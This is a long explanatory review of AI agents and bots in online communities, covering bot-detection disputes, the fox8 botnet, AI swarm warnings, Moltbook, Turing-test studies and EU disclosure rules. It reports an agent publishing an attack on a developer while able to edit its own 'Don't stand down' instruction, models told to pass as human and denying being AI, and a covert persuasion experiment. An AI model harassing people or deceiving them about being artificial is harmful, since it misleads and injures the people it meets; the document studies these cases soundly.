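An agent can follow one group's rules and break another's by doing the same thing. Hora and colleagues give examples from open-source projects. Kafka, a data-processing system, asks contributors to credit AI tools with a "Co-Authored-By" line or something similar. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" line and forbids "Co-authored-by", which some coding agents add by default. Requests, another Python project, requires contributors to delete any line that credits an LLM as co-author.

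Wikipedia's bots had the same problem. Mathbot deliberately included redirects in its lists of mathematics articles because the mathematics editors used the lists as a complete index. Other bots kept changing those links to comply with a general guideline. The editors debated for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that Mathbot would follow the guideline in articles and keep its full lists elsewhere.

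One developer in Li, Zhang and Hassan's data submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in three years without one. Reviewers did not speed up to match. To limit the difference in speed between bots and people, Wikipedia usually makes bots wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they are fighting vandalism. Kilo Code, a coding tool, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. In a pricing market, the faster party gains from being faster, so it has no reason to accept such a limit.

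Producing an edit, a security report or a pull request with an LLM takes little effort, and somebody else usually has to check it. Wikipedia's approval system shifts some of this work back to the operator, who has to describe the task and answer complaints before the bot can run. Most AI policies for open-source projects similarly require contributors to test and explain their code, but a reviewer often has to open the submission to find out whether they did.

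Responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh was unclear. The agent's operator came forward anonymously afterward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator had mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The agent's personality file contained the line "Don't stand down", but the agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line had appeared.

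Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues could link all 1,549 Wikipedia bots in their study to their owners, but nobody could do this for crabby-rathbun. A policy that holds the human contributor accountable is hard to enforce when nobody knows who that is, which is one argument for registering agents to an owner.

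## Observations of automated accounts on social media

Most social media accounts don't show whether a person or a program runs them, unlike Wikipedia's approved bots, which have named accounts and known owners. Researchers have to infer this from what an account does. Their estimates of the automated share range from under 1 per cent to more than half, and they disagree about whether automated accounts have much influence.

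### Why the counts differ

*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) noted that nobody knew how many social bots existed and that estimates varied widely. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues then estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots. According to the survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), they classified nearly 14 million English-speaking accounts, and their range reflects different assumed mixes of simple and sophisticated bots. Twitter's own disclosures, cited in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), put false or spam accounts below 5 per cent of its "monetizable" daily users.

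These figures don't necessarily conflict. Twitter counted only users it could show adverts to, which probably leaves out many programs that post without opening the site. It also counted fake and spam accounts rather than automated ones, and these groups only partly overlap. An account that automatically posts weather forecasts isn't spam, and people run some fake profiles by hand.

Some studies count posts instead of accounts, which gives a higher figure if bots post more often than people. In one labelled Twitter sample, bots made up 43 per cent of accounts and wrote 52 per cent of posts. Pew Research Center estimated in 2018 that automated accounts had posted two thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Neither result applies to Twitter as a whole.

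The number of bots a study finds also depends on the score it uses as a cut-off. Most of these studies used Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University that scores accounts by comparing them with others already labelled as human or bot. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) applied a very strict cut-off to 5,493 accounts that had copied misinformation in India, and counted only 44 of them (0.8 per cent) as bots.

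Recent figures on automated accounts on Twitter, now X, are scarce because the company ended free access to its data in 2023. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) reports that Botometer checks fell from a record 79,621 in January 2023 to none by early July. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) still uses the range from 2017.

The newest large study, *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026), traced 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to them. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, over a year before Reddit started charging for data access. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments and is now about ten times as active as all the others combined. The bots in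 the sample are mostly helpful, openly automated accounts. The method would miss covert agents like the 33 accounts on ChangeMyView, so it cannot show whether covert agents are also becoming rarer.

### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly people

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 5 per cent of them are automated. A detector catches 90 per cent of the automated accounts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

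| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated** | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| **Human** | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| **All** | 92,500 | 907,500 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, because there are 19 people for every bot and even a small error rate among that many people produces many false flags. Counting the flags would also put the share of automated accounts at 9.25 per cent, nearly twice the true share of 5 per cent.

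A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total, though not tell which flags are wrong:

true share = (flagged share − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5 per cent.

But error rates differ between groups of accounts. If the detector wrongly flags 9 per cent of the people in a new group, it flags 13 per cent of all accounts there. The same correction then gives an estimated bot share of 9.5 per cent, although the true share is still 5 per cent.

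The chance that a flagged account is a bot also depends on how common bots are. In this example the chance is 49 per cent, but it would be 76 per cent if 15 per cent of accounts were automated.

### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to politicians, openly declared bots and users whom Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. They weighted the sample so that 15 per cent were bots, in line with the 2017 estimate, and classed accounts as bots if they scored above a high cut-off of 0.76 out of 1. About 80 per cent of the bots were missed, and 41 per cent of the accounts above the cut-off were people. Scores were also unstable, with 27 per cent of the bots in the largest group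 of declared bots scoring on both sides of the cut-off over the three months.

Keller and Klinger reported that bots rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent of German parties' Twitter followers during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, used the same method and cut-off in 2019 and got 51.8 per cent. They examined 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had posted only one tweet.

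A study of tweets about vaccines counted 197,971 bots. Researchers who later obtained its data could check 121 of the flagged accounts. They found that 116 belonged to people or organisations, including a paediatrician in California and a public health officer in Kampala, and showed no sign of automation. The other five used some harmless automation, such as posting job adverts.

This is strong evidence against the published counts. Gallwitz and Kreil go further and put their best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties at zero. But finding none among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 3 per cent of all flagged accounts being bots, which would be several thousand. Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't check the accounts that Botometer had rated as human, and they would have mistaken a convincing enough bot for a person.

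Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) give the developers' side in *Social Bots*, and agree that many users misread a score as the probability that an account is a bot. Later versions of the tool therefore offered a separate probability, calculated by assuming that 15 per cent of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil object that this is circular when the aim is to estimate how many bots there are. The developers also added Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts to the tool's training data, and gave version 4 separate classifiers for different kinds of bot.

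Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare the spread of bot scores between groups or try several cut-offs, instead of picking one. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject comparing the spread, because groups with the same share of bots can have very different scores. Both teams agree that the most reliable method is to label accounts from the group under study by hand, which few large studies have the resources to do.

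### Whether bots spread falsehoods

Interest in bots grew after the 2016 US presidential election, when Bessi and Ferrara attributed 19 per cent of tweets about the election to bots. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao and colleagues, 2018) analysed 14 million tweets sharing about 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. It identified likely bots with Botometer, which scored each account using up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. Likely bots shared articles from unreliable sources disproportionately often. They were especially active just after an article appeared, and targeted popular users with mentions and replies.

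That same year, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico examined nearly 4 million tweets around Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum. They found that bots directed negative and inflammatory messages at influential people, particularly supporters of independence.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reached a different conclusion in *Science*, also in 2018. They traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some 3 million people had tweeted between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, and the difference remained after the researchers removed accounts that a detector had flagged as bots. Bots had sped up true and false stories about equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to people.

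The findings can be reconciled because Shao and colleagues asked whether bots amplify unreliable articles, while Vosoughi and colleagues asked why false stories spread further than true ones. Suppose people share a true story 500 times and a false one 900 times, and bots add 100 shares to each. The bots have helped the false story spread, but removing them leaves the gap of 400 shares unchanged.

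However, both results are uncertain. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that the Science study also relied on Botometer. Bots look more influential if a detector mistakes very active people for bots, and any bots it misses have their activity counted as human. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) again found bots deeply involved in spreading misinformation, but its automatic labelling may also have missed some bots.

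Accounts can also post a lot without reaching many people. The vaccine study followed 53,188 US Twitter users from 2017 to 2019 and concluded that these users saw little content from bots. Most of the accounts it counted as bots were run by people, so true exposure may be even lower, unless the detection tool missed many real bots. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites similar evidence on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran largely by hand. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

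### The first botnets that used language models

Bots that generate text with language models had appeared openly on social media by about 2020. On Reddit, for example, bots running OpenAI's GPT-2 talked to each other in communities set up for the purpose. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) documented one of the first covert networks, which they named fox8.

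Yang and Menczer found a network of automated accounts on Twitter because its operator had carelessly let the accounts post ChatGPT's refusals as tweets. These refusals often began with the phrase "as an AI language model". The researchers searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 were probably people quoting ChatGPT. But many of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts.

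The fox8 accounts used stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They averaged only 74 followers each, many of them other fox8 accounts. Of 1,205 tweets that revealed the software behind them, 81 per cent were refusals to write something harmful. Harmful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal, so this figure doesn't show that most of the operator's requests were harmful.

Botometer rated almost all of the fox8 accounts as human. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text did better when Yang and Menczer tested it on equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts. It then flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets such as "amen" had received high scores.

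Gallwitz and Kreil had written a year earlier that they had not yet seen a credible example of a malicious social bot. The fox8 network comes close to one, though its operators seem to have wanted money rather than political influence. Yang and Menczer did not measure whether it persuaded anyone. They expected more careful operators to filter out the refusals that gave these accounts away, so the networks that researchers have caught may be the least carefully run.

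### Warnings about swarms

In their paper on swarms, which Science published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues describe a more capable successor. The 22 authors include Christakis and Baronchelli, whose experiments with bots and conventions appear above. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards a shared goal while varying what they write,
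- adapt to people's responses in real time,
- need little human oversight, and
- can operate on several platforms.

Neither the fox8 accounts nor the accounts on ChangeMyView were a swarm. The fox8 accounts had lasting profiles and a shared goal, but Yang and Menczer believed the accounts followed preset rules and used ChatGPT only to write. The ChangeMyView accounts tailored some comments to their readers, but a person screened each one.

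Schroeder and colleagues fear false consensus most. One operator could run fifty forum accounts that write in different styles over several months, and a reader who sees these apparently independent members agree may reasonably treat their agreement as evidence. Other possible harms include mass harassment of journalists and politicians, and floods of text meant to end up in the training data of future language models. Schroeder and colleagues present these mostly as conditional risks, but they consider the last already under way, citing a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors.

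The experiments with committed minorities partly support the worry about consensus, but their players earned money for choosing the same name and had no prior attachment to any name. People are probably less willing to give up a political belief.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and strategy while the software translates, varies messages and maintains fake identities. Part of this has already happened in one state-backed campaign, whose operators published more articles after adopting AI. Readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less credible.

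### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Within days, the press was reporting on posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, declared humanity obsolete and founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

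The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned them all. Many of the agents did little or nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The paper found that their activity showed many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities.

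Other studies looked at how the agents dealt with each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and drifted away from the personalities their owners had given them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued or returned each other's attention. Agents changed their behaviour overnight when the platform's instructions set strict limits, but they mostly ignored gentler guidance.

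These findings do not show how much of the activity people directed. A security flaw let people post as any agent, and owners could tell their agents what to write at any time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), however, assumed that no people took part.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence:

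| Timing of posts | Share of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts |
|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | 15.3% |
| In between | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | 54.8% |

Li then looked for the first posts on six themes that had attracted attention and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Four accounts, apparently under common control, wrote about 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the data, almost all on one day.

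The percentages are uncertain. The true share of autonomous agents may be higher than 15.3 per cent, because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7 and fall into the middle group. Technical faults could also make an agent's timing irregular. The figure could also be too high, because a person can write a script that posts spam at perfectly regular intervals.

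Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. One account is that agents under human influence did, because someone had to reconnect them, and the other is that autonomous agents did, because they needed no such help. The timing scores were also not significantly related to the promotional content of posts or the characteristics of the agents' owners.

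Even so, the evidence that people were heavily involved does not depend on the exact percentages. It weakens the claim that a society of agents emerged on Moltbook, which was in practice a mixed network whose covert members were people. A few very popular posts and many ignored ones, for example, could result from spam, the site's ranking or owners seeking attention. Some behaviour probably did come from the agents themselves, such as the uniform vocabulary and flattering tone that persisted when the platform changed its instructions. Researchers would need to see what each owner had told the agent to do before attributing a religion or a manifesto to the agents.

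## Tests of whether people can tell agents from people

People could pass themselves off as agents on Moltbook, but most research on recognition concerns agents that pass as people. The best-known test of this is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell.

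### The three-party test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 such games, with the first results released in 2025. The players were 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human witness. Judges chatted with both witnesses side by side for up to five minutes. Some games used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention. In a further 396 games, conversations lasted 15 minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

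The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
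| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so GPT-4.5 with a persona was judged human more often than the real people it competed against. Judges can only compare a witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many people did. A judge could still have told the two apart about 73 per cent of the time by always choosing the witness who seemed less human.

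Judges mistook ELIZA for a person in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games. Some were probably inattentive, but others said it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made someone a better judge. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Both tactics would also seem odd in an ordinary conversation with a stranger on a forum.

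### What a persona changes

With or without a persona, the models' instructions told them to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them the rules of the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36 to 73 per cent and Llama's from 38 to 56 per cent.

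Judges most often explained their choice by citing the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. One of their more reliable clues was that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. A model's usual fluency and broad knowledge therefore make it easier to identify, and a persona can lead it to write less carefully and show less knowledge.

Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the rates reflect a well-chosen prompt, and an average one may do worse. The human witnesses got no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen point out that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

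Instructions made a similar difference in the tangram game that Jones and colleagues ran. The standard GPT-5 convinced 12 per cent of its partners that it was human, compared with 59 per cent for the version told to use a more human style. Even that version fell well short of real people, since 84 per cent of players with a human partner recognised that partner as human. This is the relevant benchmark, rather than 50 per cent, because each player met only one partner and could call any partner human.

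In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model seems to have done both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to the model and asked it to write the persona prompt itself. The model wrote instructions to use hesitations, small inconsistencies and light sarcasm, and to avoid lists and constant friendly approval.

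Segersven and Henttonen ran the experiment in Finnish. They expected this to help judges, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Each of 36 judges asked at least three questions of both a person and GPT-5.2. Seventeen chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. With so few verdicts, the true success rate could be as high as about two in three. The software gave the model the length of the person's answer, which removed length as a possible clue.

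Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two. Language had been the best clue in earlier tests where people imitated members of another group. Judges who still relied on it expected a weakness in language that the model no longer had.

### Groups and voices

In Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues' *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 agents chatted in groups of four for three minutes, then said which of the others were human. The people were 72 per cent accurate. The paper presents this as the share of completely correct answers, but its other figures fit better if it is the share of individual judgements that were correct.

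On that reading, 72 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who called everyone an agent would have been right just as often. Half of the members whom people labelled human were agents. Still, people had some skill, since they recognised about two thirds of the humans and mistook only about a quarter of the agents for humans. The agents ran small open models, and they wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, with about half as many spelling errors.

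*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real Reddit conversations from ones that language models had written. Participants failed in 39 per cent of cases. Many said the artificial conversations were too polite and lacked slang, swearing and personal stories, all of which a persona prompt can supply.

Speech was still a barrier to passing as human in early 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) ran a Turing test for spoken conversation, and none of the systems passed. Synthetic voices sounded less human than people did, even when the script closely resembled a real conversation.

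### Agents among people on a Mastodon server

Judges in a Turing test decide after a few minutes, while members of a forum may see the same accounts for days. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, recreated the forum setting on a private server running Mastodon, software for social networks similar to Twitter. They wrote ten personas, many of them based on fake accounts from real political campaigns, and ran each on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, which produced 30 agents. In each of three four-day rounds, the agents discussed world news with students, who afterwards ticked the accounts they believed were bots. The results come from 36 surveys by 26 people, some of whom took part twice.

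The students classified 42 per cent of the accounts correctly. This low score mainly reflects their hesitation to call an account a bot, even though they knew there were bots on the server. By the paper's figures, about 70 per cent of the accounts were agents, so someone who ticked every account as a bot would have scored about 70 per cent without any skill. The students ticked very few accounts and caught only 21 to 25 per cent of the agents, depending on the model.

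How easily people spotted an agent depended much more on its persona than on its model. A standard score combines the share of agents people caught with the share of their accusations that were right. It ranged from 13 to 59 per cent across personas, but only from 31 to 36 per cent across models. The easiest persona to spot was a humorous, optimistic account aimed at young voters. Two of the hardest were a freelance journalist who joked about punctuation and a campaigner on environmental politics.

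The experiment made people unusually hard to tell from agents because each student also had to play a persona, described in the same words as the agents' prompts. On the other hand, the agents, unlike current ones, had no memory of earlier conversations.

In a follow-up study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 people each read two of the resulting threads. They could not reply or ask questions, and they also scored 42 per cent. They felt less comfortable reading posts they thought a bot had written.

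### A week with an unsuspected partner

Outside an experiment, people often have no warning that a partner may be artificial. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers build a friendship or romance over weeks before proposing a fake investment. The researchers told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for a week, but one partner was a human operator and the other was an LLM agent set up to text like a person.

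Participants reported significantly more emotional trust in the LLM agent than in the human (P = 0.007). They also complied with 46 per cent of the agent's requests, compared with 18 per cent of the human's. If each participant made one decision, ten people complied with the agent and four with the human. A study this small can show that an agent can win trust over a week, but it can give only a rough estimate of how much more trust the agent wins than a person. The comparison also depends on the human operators, and a more engaging person might have done better.

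Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. An agent could replace most of that labour without handling the money. Asking a partner whether it is an AI offers little protection, because models from all the major companies denied being one in the researchers' tests.

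### The undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

Unlike Gressel and colleagues' participants, the ChangeMyView members who received AI-written comments had not agreed to join a study. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the University of Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended its decision. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

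The moderators answered that nobody had asked them. They said they regularly help researchers who ask, and that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing them. They added that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on downloaded ChangeMyView threads without experimenting on members.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum itself and asked whether its members would still trust that they were talking to people.

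The team's use of personal data drew a further objection. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt that the team used to profile posters. In it, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers' defence is only partly convincing. Telling posters which comments were artificial would have spoiled the test, but asking the moderators beforehand would not have. The moderators would probably have refused, and the researchers had no right to avoid a refusal by not asking.

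The university first told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that preventing publication would be disproportionate, and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. Within days, its position changed. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" before it began. The committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university promised an investigation and a stricter review process that would involve online communities in advance. The researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands.

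The headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* describes the AI posts as three to six times more persuasive than people. These multiples match the success rates given earlier, but they don't show that AI argues three to six times better, partly because many of the comments relied on an invented life story. A trauma counsellor's opinion about trauma carries weight because of the counsellor's experience, and the AI had no such experience.

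The experiment is better evidence about recognition, since the researchers report that no member voiced a suspicion in four months. But nobody asked the members what they thought either, so some may have had doubts and said nothing, much as the students on the Mastodon server left most of the agents unticked.

### Taking people for bots

The same tests also measured false suspicion, because judges sometimes took real people for machines:

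| Test | Share of judgements that took real people for machines |
|---|---|
| Tangram game (Jones and colleagues) | 12% and 16% in two experiments |
| Spoken English (*Human or Machine?*) | 13% |
| Spoken Chinese (*Human or Machine?*) | 30% |
| Group chat (Di Maio and colleagues) | 34% |

In a three-party test, the more human the agents seem, the more often judges mistake the real person for an agent. In the Finnish test, this was most likely to happen to people who wrote correct standard Finnish.

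Outside such tests, people tend to overestimate how many bots there are. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (2026) ("Why people see bots where there are none"), from the Ukrainian news site Texty, describes a 2023 Indiana University study in which participants overestimated both the number of social bots and their own ability to recognise them. They also thought bots could influence other people more easily than them. According to the study's title, exposure to bots strengthens such biases and people's support for regulation. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article put the share of bots on Reddit at 95 per cent, without giving evidence.

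People also use "bot" loosely, for spammers, fake profiles and automated accounts. This makes it easy to call a political opponent a bot instead of answering their argument. In 2026 a story spread that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, formerly research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Texty's readers that unconfirmed stories like this appeal because they support the comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real. Her explanation is plausible, but one story isn't enough to establish how often people mistake opponents for bots.

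### How suspicion alone can end trust

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone on a forum can do a stranger a favour. If the stranger returns it, she gains 1 point, and if not, she loses 1. People return favours 80 per cent of the time and agents 20 per cent. She cannot tell them apart, but believes that a share *q* of the strangers are agents. She therefore expects a favour to be returned with probability

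0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*.

Since the gain and the loss are equal, trusting is worthwhile only if this probability is above one half, which means *q* must be below one half.

Now suppose that only 5 per cent of strangers are agents, but everyone believes that 60 per cent are. Strangers would return 77 per cent of favours, so offering one would earn an average profit of 0.54 points. But people expect strangers to return only 44 per cent, which would mean an average loss of 0.12 points, so nobody offers a favour. The false belief can last indefinitely, because people who never offer strangers favours don't find out how many would be returned.

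Trust is more fragile when the possible loss is larger. If a person loses 3 points instead of 1 when a favour is not returned, trusting is worthwhile only when the chance of a return is above 75 per cent. The person must then believe that fewer than one in twelve partners are agents.

Suspicion can also make people less reliable. In the trust game described earlier, people were much less likely to repay a partner they believed to be an AI. If doubts about who is asking cut the rate at which people reciprocate from 80 to 60 per cent, the limit in the original example falls from one half to one quarter.

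If agents returned favours as often as people do, their share would make no difference to her earnings. The calculation also changes if she can recognise some of them. Suppose she believes that 60 of 100 strangers are agents, but is as good a judge as the people in the group chats, who mistook about a quarter of agents for humans and recognised two thirds of the humans. She would expect about 42 strangers to seem human, of whom 15 (36 per cent) would be agents, so she would still gain by trusting those 42. If the agents seem as human as people do, she can rely only on her belief about how many there are.

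## Laws and platform rules that require agents to be disclosed

If agents had to identify themselves, people would not need to guess how many strangers on a forum are artificial. Lawmakers have written several disclosure rules since 2018. Most apply to companies that sell something or offer a chatbot as a product, and few clearly cover an agent that posts on a forum under a person's name.

### The case for disclosure

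The computer scientist Toby Walsh made an early proposal for disclosure in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016). The name refers to a British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles. Walsh wanted designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and each system to identify itself at the start of any interaction.

One argument for such a rule is that people have a right to know whom they are dealing with. Lori Wilson, a member of the California Assembly, made this argument in support of a bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The right applies even when the deception causes no other harm. Someone who confides about her divorce in a stranger who is actually an agent may get good advice, but she has still been misled about something that probably mattered to her.

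Disclosure is also meant to protect people from manipulation by helping them judge how much to trust what they read. A reader who knew that the trauma counsellor on ChangeMyView was software would have discounted its claimed experience. But a label may do little against an argument that doesn't depend on who makes it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues found that people mostly believed labels saying that policy messages were AI-generated, but the labels barely changed how much the messages persuaded them.

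The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned with trust as a shared resource. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he compared software that passes as human to counterfeit money and called for severe penalties for making it or passing it on. A forger gains from each fake note, while everyone who uses money has to doubt it. Similarly, the operator of a covert agent gains from people's trust, and strangers later become more suspicious of real people.

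### The European Union's AI Act

The broadest Western rule is in the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, puts the main duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

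The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. They list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems covered. The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, nor is a notice in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant". An AI system must disclose that it is artificial if someone asks what it is.

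Under the guidelines, an agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. This would help in cases like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, where nobody could identify the agent's operator. But Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a court might not accept the wider duty.

Suppose a company sells an agent that can run a forum account, and a customer has it post as "Emma, 34, nurse". The company must design the agent to disclose that it is AI. If the customer switches the disclosure off, the duty to disclose an interaction does not apply to her, because it falls on the system's provider and she is a deployer (someone who uses a system). A person who assembles an agent herself might count as its provider. Because the duty concerns interaction, people who only read Emma's posts have less protection than those who talk to Emma.

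Deployers have a separate duty to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this to include opinions on politics or public health, so it could cover many forum posts. The duty does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, or to text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and the guidelines recommend publishing the responsible party's name and contact details. Reading a comment only to screen it for harm, as the Zurich researchers did on ChangeMyView, would not qualify as review.

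A similar experiment might still be exempt from both duties, because the AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers who test whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Such researchers must follow data protection law and research ethics. The exemption therefore leaves the dispute over consent on ChangeMyView to universities and other laws.

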